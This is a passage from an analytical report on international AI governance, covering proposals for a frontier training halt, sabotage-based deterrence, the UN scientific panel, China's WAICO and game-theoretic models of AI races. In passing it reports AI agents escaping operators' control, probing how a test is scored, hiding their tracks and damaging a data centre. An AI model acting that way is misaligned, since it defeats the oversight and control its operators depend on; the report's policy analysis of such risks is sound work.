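The project they fear most is an "intelligence recursion", their term for recursive self-improvement carried out entirely by AI. They imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of development into a year. Ordinary AI services would not be targets, and both countries could go on competing in chips, drones and commercial AI.

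A government that wanted to stop a rival could escalate in steps:

1. Spy on the developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secretly damage the training run, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
3. Openly attack the data centre or its power supply with cyber weapons.
4. Bomb the data centre or its power plant.
5. Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberattacks to be enough to sabotage a project in most cases. A state could try to protect its data centre by burying it, but construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime. They don't want the standoff to last for decades. The risk of attack would give each country a reason to accept inspections showing that its projects were harmless, which could eventually lead to a verified agreement.

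### Whether the risk justifies the cost

Some opponents of a pause think the danger is unproven. Improve the News, a news digest, summarises their argument that the fear rests on a chain of assumptions that real AI systems have already disproved, and that governments should not regulate what nobody has built. The first claim is overstated, since no existing system is a superintelligence and so none can show how one would behave. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence that agents can escape their operators' control, but trying to learn how a test is scored is very different from trying to take over the world.

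The risk estimates that supporters cite are opinions rather than measurements. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that societies don't accept odds anywhere near 10% in other fields, such as nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the first atomic test, before which the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

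A halt lasting decades would also deprive people of medicines and other advances that more capable general models might have produced. The draft's exceptions for medical AI would preserve some of these benefits, but nobody knows how many. Opponents add that defenders need experience with advanced AI to protect against misuse. Under the draft, defenders could still use existing models to find and fix software flaws, though criminals could use the same models to exploit those flaws. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can keep up in every field, and give biological weapons as an example.

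Uncertainty about the danger is a better reason to build the means to stop than to stop at 10²⁴ FLOP now. Tracking chips and preparing inspections would cost far less than a halt and would be useful even if the danger proved small. But delaying a halt is also risky, because chips spread, methods improve, and a company might train a dangerous model before these measures were ready.

### Who would lose from a halt

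A halt would freeze the current ranking of countries and companies. The United States would keep its better existing models, and the ban on improving AI chips would stop Chinese chipmakers from catching up with TSMC. But both countries would face the same limit, so the United States could no longer use its much larger stock of chips to train bigger models. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead under their plan. Opponents in each country could therefore say that the other side had won.

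Countries other than the United States and China would have less say. Washington and Beijing could amend the agreement without the other members, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to any country that stayed out. The MIRI team replies that a small council can react quickly, that it could admit more states later, and that members would get supervised access to AI infrastructure. That access would let a country use AI but would not give it a say in setting the limits.

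Enforcing a halt would also give governments new powers over scientists, including the power to stop people from publishing or teaching banned research, which governments would have to use. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in other countries and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues cite American law on nuclear secrets, which makes some information secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. But the US Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule violates free speech. A case against the magazine *The Progressive* could have tested the rule, but the government dropped the case in 1979.

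Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger of abuse but think the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unmatched power. To guard against abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, oversight by several countries and public reporting. Those safeguards would be weakest in China, where citizens have no independent courts. The comparison also depends on timing, because if superintelligence is decades away, people would live under the surveillance long before it prevented anything.

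### Whether threats of sabotage could start a war

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an unmistakable attack. Sabotage of an AI project would have to come before the danger was certain, and Hendrycks and colleagues set no measurable point at which a project becomes intolerable. A government might destroy a harmless project by striking too early, or wait until it was too late to stop a dangerous one. Fear of acting too late would push both sides towards striking early.

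Secrecy also makes sabotage a weaker deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert attacks partly because training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which would hide the sabotage. But a developer that cannot recognise sabotage cannot be deterred by it, and may also blame a rival for an ordinary fault. The threat of sabotage would weaken the incident channel too. If an escaped American agent damaged a Chinese data centre, Beijing would be less likely to believe it was an accident if Washington had said it was ready to sabotage Chinese AI.

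The precedents for enforcing limits by sabotage or force are not reassuring. Supporters of enforcement point to Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and to the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. China and the United States can now destroy each other's cities, so a threat to bomb a data centre is more dangerous and less credible.

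Hendrycks and colleagues reply that governments will be tempted by sabotage whether or not anyone writes a strategy for it, so they should make sabotage safer. They propose that each side explain its escalation steps in advance, build large data centres far from cities, and prefer cyberattacks to bombs. They also want both sides to agree formally not to fortify their data centres, much as Washington and Moscow agreed to limit their missile defences in a 1972 treaty. These precautions would reduce the danger, but several require the two governments to negotiate and keep promises, so a strategy meant to work without a treaty would still need some of the trust that a treaty requires.

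## The case for rules made by all countries

Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials could change the worldwide limit on AI training without asking the treaty's other members. Supporters of universal rules object to this whatever the limit is. They argue that AI will affect people everywhere, so two governments and a few companies should not decide how it develops. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

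The argument is partly about fairness and partly about enforcement. A rule made by the United States and China binds developers in other countries only if those countries' governments enforce it, and governments have more reason to enforce rules they helped to write. Other countries can also be victims, as Australia was.

These practical reasons apply to some dangers more than others. Preventing the misuse of open-weight models requires help from many states. A cap on the largest training runs mainly requires the United States and China to take part, so the case for including every other country in it rests mainly on fairness.

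The United Nations and WAICO could each bring more countries into making the rules for AI. The UN has 193 member states but little power over AI, while WAICO has far fewer members and a powerful sponsor, China.

### The UN panel and dialogue

The United States and China each led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. That year, UN members also agreed on the Global Digital Compact, which promised better international governance of AI. In 2025, General Assembly resolution 79/325 covered two new bodies: a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for discussing the rules.

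The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, in time for the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel has 40 members, drawn from all five UN regions. Its mandate is scientific and non-political, so it assesses the evidence on AI and leaves decisions to governments. The report covers seven fields, including the science of AI, its economic effects, security, human rights and child safety. Above all, the panel warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It adds that governments need evidence to act, but may not have clear evidence until it is too late.

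The panel's timetable shows how hard that problem is. OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face four days after the Dialogue closed, but the panel's next annual report isn't due until the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The panel also plans shorter briefs on fast-moving issues, which could reach governments sooner. Beijing can easily dismiss a finding by a national testing body such as CAISI, but would find it harder to dismiss one by a panel with members from every region.

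The first Dialogue made no binding rules. The new institutions launched in Geneva that week came from a neighbouring event, the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a new commission whose 40-odd members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Neither the American nor the Chinese government belongs to it. The commission is supposed to widen access to AI and build trust, but it has no power to make rules. It is modelled on a broadband commission that began work in 2010. After 15 years of that commission's advocacy, about a quarter of the world's population is still offline.

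The members include large technology firms but no civil society groups or academics, which is awkward for anyone who objects to rule by a few companies. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who signed an open letter of protest, argues that groups working with vulnerable people hear first about harm from AI.

### Technical standards in place of a treaty

Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said in Geneva that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate. His colleague Bilel Jamoussi thinks the most practical place to start is with technical standards, which are published specifications that companies may choose to follow. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. In July 2026 an international group began building a testing system based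 on that standard.

The ITU also set up a group to work on verifying the identity of AI agents. A standard for this could help investigators in a case like the imagined hospital intrusion, though less so if the agent hid its tracks, as OpenAI's agent did.

Companies have commercial reasons to follow voluntary standards. Philippe Metzger, head of the International Electrotechnical Commission, another standards body, says compliance brings credibility, access to markets and easier financing. The people who write a benchmark therefore influence what buyers around the world accept as safe.

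Chinese institutions have understood the importance of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) better than most. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads the ITU's work on evaluation, and Chinese leaders run its new group on robots and other AI with a physical body. Arnaud Taddei of the American company Broadcom, who chairs an ITU group on cybersecurity standards, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. Although the ITU is formally open to all countries, they evidently don't have equal influence, because a government that cannot pay engineers to attend the meetings will have little effect on the text of the standards.

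### What WAICO's members have signed

In 2023, China set out its ideas for governing AI in a declaration called the Global AI Governance Initiative. On 26 July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO, along with a 13-point action plan. By June 2026 Beijing was stepping up preparations and inviting all countries to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, and Guterres attended the ceremony.

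China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to promote cooperation on AI and keep its development beneficial, safe and fair. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by RCC, a regional communications body to which six of the founders belong, lists more practical functions: harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source software. The Russian business site Klerk.ru adds that WAICO will help members align their national strategies and run joint research and education projects. None of these functions would limit what a developer may build.

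Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* lists the founding countries. The website mostly covers cars, but its list fits the regional totals in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more governments signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

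| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
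| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members in November, one more than these 37, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

The first 29 signatories included no member of the G7 group of rich democracies and no European Union country, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. India, Nigeria, Mexico and Saudi Arabia are also missing from the 37 named signatories. India's absence matters most, because it has the world's largest population and hosted the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi. Without it, WAICO can hardly claim to represent the Global South as a whole. The conference that followed the signing drew wider participation, with official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to Shanghai Municipal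 Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

It is unclear whether WAICO legally exists yet. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, ratified the agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to ratify it. Russia's government accepted it later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to the news agency Tatar-inform. China is the depositary, the state that keeps the treaty and receives such notices. Klerk.ru reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so it may have confused the two.

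China's summary of the agreement doesn't give a voting rule, a budget or the number of ratifications needed. If each state has one vote, the 13 African signatories hold about a third of the total and China holds one vote in 38. If votes depend on contributions, China could outvote many of the other members combined. Even with equal votes, a country that pays most of the staff can strongly influence what they work on.

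### How WAICO compares with other bodies

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposed organisation with 14 other AI bodies and agreements. They finished in June, before the signing, so they scored WAICO on China's stated plans. For each case they judged how much emphasis the founding documents place on several principles, scoring each principle 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of them into one index:

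orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

They also rated how widely each body opens its membership, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for all states, and gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. A selection of their results:

| Body or agreement | Orientation | Openness of membership (0–1) | Formal machinery (0–5) |
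|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN panel and dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Seoul summit declaration, 2024 | −0.5 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Bletchley summit declaration, 2023 | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the only standing organisation that is open to any state, applies no test of political values and centres its agenda on development. None of the eight Western-led bodies in their sample puts development at the centre, and most give it no weight. WAICO is therefore responding to a real gap, although it had almost none of the institutional structures it would need to fill it.

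The index makes the contrast with the UN bodies look sharper than it is. It adds the scores for three principles and subtracts those for only two, so a body that gave full weight to all five would score +1 rather than zero, the same as UNESCO. WAICO's +2 is only one point higher, and it doesn't mean that WAICO ignores safety, since China's 2025 action plan includes "safety and controllability" among its principles. The scores are also one team's judgements, and the team did not formally check whether other readers would give the same ones. Three of the five researchers work in industrial engineering at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and another works in its school of social sciences.

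Guey and colleagues made three predictions about WAICO's final form, two of which can be checked against the list of signatories. As they expected, most members are developing countries. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a group launched in 2020 that admits countries committed to human rights and shared democratic values. The overlap is small, but Brazil, Senegal and Serbia have belonged to both, so countries can join WAICO without choosing a side. The third prediction was that WAICO would set no political condition for joining, and China's summary mentions none.

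The series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and reached New Delhi in 2026 is a looser alternative. Guey and colleagues classify the first two summits as clubs, with participation that was broader than in most Western-led bodies but far from universal. They found no emphasis on the global AI divide in the Bletchley declaration and some in the Seoul declaration six months later. Because each host starts afresh, the summits can change their agenda that quickly, but nobody is responsible for carrying out what the previous summit declared.

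### Whether universal bodies are too slow

Annalena Baerbock, president of the UN General Assembly, conceded in Geneva that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible". Stokel-Walker also quotes Anja Kaspersen of the engineering association IEEE, who thought a treaty would be difficult to reach before the 2027 Dialogue. AI models improve within months, so a rule that took five years to negotiate might apply to systems no longer in use.

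Talks between two countries have not been quick either. The first and second official American-Chinese dialogues on AI were 28 months apart. In that time the UN agreed on its compact, set up the panel and held the first Dialogue. China turned its WAICO proposal into a signed agreement in less than a year. But none of these processes required a government to give up anything it valued, so they show that many states can create an institution quickly, not that they could agree on limits.

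A better reply to the complaint that universal bodies are too slow is that they don't have to do the urgent work. A panel can establish facts and a standards body can define terms while the governments with frontier AI companies handle emergencies. But larger states would then decide how to respond to dangers that smaller states had only helped to describe.

### Whether WAICO serves Chinese influence

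China proposed WAICO, hosts it, holds its treaty and was the first to ratify it. According to La Verità, China's foreign ministry also says that Beijing will run the organisation's operations in the meantime, on the principle of joint consultation. WAICO's functions suit Chinese companies too, because common standards that favoured open systems would help their open-weight models.

WAICO could also help Beijing in its dispute with Washington over chips. At the Shanghai conference, Xi criticised American restrictions on exports of advanced semiconductors and warned against stretching national security too far in AI. If 38 states jointly took that position, American export controls would look less like part of a rivalry between two countries and more like a barrier to development. The Business Times suggests that WAICO could shape how the world uses AI even without formal authority.

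Xiong (2026), in *Meet the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, argues on the members' behalf that developing countries need the means to build and run AI before they need rules for frontier systems they don't make. He draws on Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University, who wants countries to build infrastructure, skills and data together instead of buying finished products from abroad. Shen warns against exporting closed platforms, which tie a country to one supplier. He also warns against treating sovereignty as a reason to rebuild everything from scratch, which would waste money and leave countries with outdated technology. Xiong is openly sympathetic to the organization and overstates its unity by placing all 29 founders in the Global South, which doesn't usually include Russia, Belarus or Serbia.

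Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are large enough to have joined WAICO for their own reasons, and membership doesn't stop them from buying American technology. Chinese sponsorship doesn't have to keep Western countries away either. Beijing founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank a decade earlier and holds about a quarter of the votes, enough to block major decisions, yet Britain, France, Germany and Italy joined as founding members. They could see the bank's capital and voting shares. WAICO would be easier to judge if Beijing promoted the organization's budget and voting rules as prominently as its aims.

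Open membership has a drawback for people living under repressive governments. An organisation that accepts any sovereign state will admit Myanmar's military rulers on the same terms as Brazil's elected government. Supporters can point to a Chinese plan for AI cooperation, released the day after the signing, that commits to eliminating racism and other bias in algorithms. The plan covers discrimination, but censorship and police surveillance are the bigger danger in several member states. An organisation that selects countries by their values can demand more of its members on both, though it has no influence over the governments it excludes.

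### Whether UN policy strengthens the largest firms

In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, Bradley McNeil (2026) argues that the UN is too keen to spread AI quickly, which is the opposite of the complaint about slowness. He notes that the panel itself found computing power, data and engineers to be concentrated in a few firms and countries, yet it urges rapid adoption of AI in health, education and farming. Poorer countries lack the infrastructure for that, so they would have to attract private investment and expertise, much of it from the same firms. A country could build data centres through its own companies and still rely on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models.

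McNeil has similar doubts about the panel's proposal for a Global AI Fund. If technology companies contributed computing time, models or training instead of money, recipients would gain access to AI but become more dependent on those companies. He also finds that warnings about concentrated power in a 2023 UN report had largely disappeared by the time governments adopted the Global Digital Compact.

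The panel recognises the danger, and McNeil himself quotes its warning that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may lose "practical control" over standards and safeguards. The panel suggests that groups of countries pool their money, data, energy and talent, since few could develop advanced AI alone. The design of a fund would also matter. A health ministry with a cash grant could choose between suppliers or run an open-weight model on its own machines, while one that received free credits from a single cloud company would find it expensive to switch when the credits ran out.

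McNeil's argument is a good reason to distrust donations in kind, but it doesn't show that poorer countries would be better off waiting. A country that waits also has no control over AI, and in the meantime it goes without the medical and educational uses. He concedes that the UN cannot pass binding measures to redistribute control of AI, but he asks it at least to admit that spreading AI and reducing the concentration of control over it are different goals. WAICO should also be judged on whether it reduces that concentration, because replacing American suppliers with Chinese ones would leave its members just as dependent.

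### A first step or a substitute

Opponents of rule by two powers fear the kind of joint guardrails Trump has promised with Xi, because the United States and China could settle the matters that concern them and lose interest in everyone else. The counterargument is that no wider system of rules can work without these two countries. If they can't agree on what counts as an AI incident, a definition written by the other 191 UN members will have little effect on the companies involved.

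Wang Yi wants the bilateral talks to cover rules for the whole world. Guey and colleagues note that Chinese officials present the UN as the main venue for global rules, and they think WAICO will most likely become a place where developing countries agree on a common position to take to larger forums. China could therefore use both bodies to bring the results of its talks with the United States to other countries. But supporters of universal rules object to two governments drafting rules for everyone. Trump has rejected "globalist regulation" of AI, so his administration is unlikely to take a bilateral deal to the UN.

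Some agreements between the United States and China would be much easier than others to extend to more countries. The two governments could promise to warn any country that an escaped agent had entered, which would do them little harm beyond embarrassment. Other states could also adopt a common definition of an incident, perhaps through the ITU, if they had a chance to amend it first. Limits on training would be harder to extend. Pakistan has already warned the Security Council about safety measures that deny countries technology, and a ceiling set by the two leading powers would confirm that suspicion unless other countries got a vote on the ceiling or a share of the benefits. The MIRI draft would require more countries to obey its rules but leave the decisions to a two-member council.

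The bilateral commitments of 2026 are too limited to replace a wider regime. They also do not start one, because neither September text lets a third country join the incident channel or receive an alert through it. American and Chinese officials have not yet written the channel's procedures and could still add a duty to warn other countries. Without that duty, the next country in Australia's position may again have to wait for an email from the company.

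## Would either government hold back if the other did?

An agreement to be careful with AI, whether between two governments or 193, won't last if Washington or Beijing would rather race while the other holds back. Their choice depends largely on how dangerous each thinks a race would be. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes this connection precisely. An invented example with small numbers shows how.

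### One game, three answers

Suppose two countries each choose whether to be careful or to race. If both are careful, each gains 6. A country that races alone gains 8, because it pulls ahead, while its careful rival gains only 1. If both race, neither pulls ahead and each gains 4. Racing can also cause a disaster that hurts both countries, wherever it starts. Let the expected loss to each country, meaning the chance of a disaster multiplied by the damage, be R if both race and R/2 if only one does. R rises if a government comes to think a disaster is more likely or more damaging.

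Subtracting these losses leaves each country with the following:

| R | Both careful | Lone racer | Careful rival of a racer | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 2 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 5 | 6 | 5.5 | −1.5 | −1 | Do what the rival does |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | −3 | −4 | Take care, whatever the rival does |

When R is 2, racing earns 7 instead of 6 against a careful rival, and 2 instead of 0 against a racer. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 6 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone can't solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise.

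When R is 5, each country prefers to do whatever its rival does. This is an assurance game, in which both countries being careful or both racing can last. When R is 8, being careful is better whatever the rival does, so neither country needs a promise from the other.

Racing raises a country's gain from 6 to 8 if its rival is careful, and from 1 to 4 if its rival races. In both cases, it also adds R/2 to the expected loss. A country therefore does better by racing only if R is below 4 when its rival is careful, or below 6 when its rival races.

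If R is between 4 and 6, a country should choose care if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is greater than 3 − R/2. This threshold is 50% when R is 5 and 90% when R is 4.2, so a government that is only just worried enough to want mutual care would need to be almost certain that its rival will be careful.

The two governments may also rate the danger differently. If Washington puts R at 2 and Beijing puts it at 5, Washington races whatever Beijing does, and Beijing races in response. Better communication would help only if it changed Washington's estimate. If one side puts R at 5 and the other at 8, both will be careful, provided the less worried side knows how worried its rival is.

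Much also depends on whether a second racer adds to the risk. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) analyzes a similar game, first with risks that add up and then with risks that don't. Suppose that in the example above a single racer were enough to cause the full loss R. A country facing a racer would then get 4 − R by racing and 1 − R by holding back, so it would race however large R was, since its own care could no longer protect anyone. Mutual care would still be stable for any R above 2, but it would depend entirely on each country trusting the other to hold back. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this general kind rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

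### What the example leaves out

Nobody has measured the numbers in the table, and small changes to them can change the result. If a lone racer gained 7 instead of 8, the prisoner's dilemma would end at R = 2 instead of R = 4. The prize is probably smaller than racers assume. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that AI competition has no finish line and that discoveries spread quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later.

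The example also treats each country as a single decision-maker that chooses once, between two extremes, without seeing what its rival does. Real governments depend on companies that compete with each other, and governments can change course as they learn more. Third countries can also cause disasters.

The example also assumes that neither country starts ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes a lead in its model, in which each state either pauses or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Three of the model's four possible results match the table. In the fourth, the leader is worried enough to pause, but the country behind sees a chance to overtake and races. American opponents of a slowdown expect this result. Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control is rising, which would make a joint pause more likely. But they rely mostly on open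 letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of what governments believe. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

The better choice can also depend on whether players consider a single round or the whole race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which unsafe development gives a player a higher payoff in every round, whatever the rival does. If nothing goes wrong, two players who are always unsafe expect a total payoff of 68 each, against 59 for two who are always safe. But the risk builds up over the race, and once the chance of losing everything passes about 13%, both would have done better to stay safe. A government that judges each new model separately could miss this.

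Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can speed up or slow down at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of that research. They find the same three ranges. At low risk the companies can only race, at high risk they only pace themselves, and in between either can happen. They think their results may also apply to the United States and China.

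In the version where the companies pace themselves, the leader waits for safety research while the company behind keeps racing until it catches up. If the same is true of countries, Chinese companies' efforts to close the gap don't prove that Beijing would refuse to slow down at the frontier.

### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known model of an AI race predates today's chatbots. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. The model has five variables:

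- *c*, a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
- *s*, the safety it chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- µ, the importance of capability compared with risk-taking. When µ is high, skipping precautions gains a team little.
- *e*, the enmity between teams. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- *n*, the number of teams.

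The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But it has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. More enmity (*e*) and more teams (*n*) both raise the chance of disaster.

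Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between teams nearly halves the danger in the two cases that carry any danger. Going from two teams to five sharply raises the danger, although extra teams reduce it in some cases where teams know only their own capability. In those cases, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

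The surprising finding is that teams are safest when nobody knows who is ahead, because a team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to take risks. But if enmity and µ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

Fudenberg and Koh seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their latest models for a while, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. But the two results apply to different situations. Teams in the older model choose their level of safety once and can't react to each other, so they can only use information to judge how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can also use it to respond when a rival speeds up. Two governments that want to slow down together are in this second situation, though whether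 they could detect cheating is a separate problem.

Enmity in this model, *e*, is what a team loses by being beaten as a share of what it would lose in a disaster. If a government decides that a disaster would be twice as bad as it had thought, *e* falls by half, even if it likes its rival no better. The United States and China could therefore make a race safer by agreeing on the evidence of danger, even if relations between them don't improve first.

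### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China is not racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental tasks. They say most of China's influential policy advisers don't think AGI is imminent, and that China's leaders haven't made AGI a national target.

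China's official plans suggest that building AGI is not a priority. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The initiative is meant to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a state-led attempt to build AGI would probably require.

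Spending supports the same conclusion. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised, including from its public share offering, with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. But this compares a start-up with the best-funded American company, and China's technology giants have far more money than Zhipu. Roussel and colleagues cite a critic of a moratorium who points to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. So at least one large Chinese company says it is pursuing superintelligence, which the state's plans leave out.

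Low spending on frontier training doesn't show that Beijing wants restraint, however, since a country that couldn't afford to race would also spend little. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes China as competing in other areas, namely efficient models, AI adoption, and robots and other physical uses. It attributes this partly to government priorities and partly to a shortage of computing power and capital. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that the strategy suits China's strengths, such as its industry and its specialised data.

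Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a more cautious case for restraint in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing" but may feel compelled to start if it thinks the United States is racing. Many in Washington think China is already racing. Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator told a congressional hearing that "we are in a race, and the stakes could not be higher" (Washington Examiner, *The US-China AI war heats up*).

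Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a race. China competes hard to sell AI, use it and make its own chips, but the evidence that its government is racing to build superintelligence is weak.

### China's safety rules and what developers test

China regulates AI products more heavily than the United States does at the federal level. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard sets out the tests, one of which requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer.

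These rules show that Beijing will delay a product for what it considers safety. But the standard's list of 31 risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values" and continues with risks such as discrimination and commercial wrongdoing. A model could meet the standard and still help someone attack a power grid. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, does discuss loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, but companies don't have to follow it.

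Concordia AI tracks this work in its *State of AI Safety in China* reports. It found that China issued at least as many national AI standards in the first half of 2025 as in the previous three years combined, and that Chinese research papers on frontier safety more than doubled in a year. In July 2025, Concordia and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk framework that sets red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Concordia promotes international cooperation on safety, so it has a reason to highlight progress. The number of standards and papers can also grow without any company holding back a model.

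Developers' actions are less encouraging. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments that included testing their models for dangers, but few leading developers had published any test results by 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had weak safeguards, and no known Chinese rule required the company to prove that the model was safe before releasing its weights.

Beijing worries about AI but doesn't yet act as though R were 8 in the game. It seems to give more weight to disorder at home than to a disaster that would hurt both countries. It might still accept a joint limit, particularly one that also held back the American companies ahead of it, but its motive would partly be to catch up.

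### What Washington's policy implies

Trump began his second term by cancelling President Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information. Arbel and Tokson collect later statements by his officials, some of which come close to giving values for the game. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in effect claimed that R is low when he wrote, about military AI, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Vice President JD Vance warned that if America paused for safety, it could end up "enslaved" to AI controlled by China, which would be a very low payoff for the careful side.

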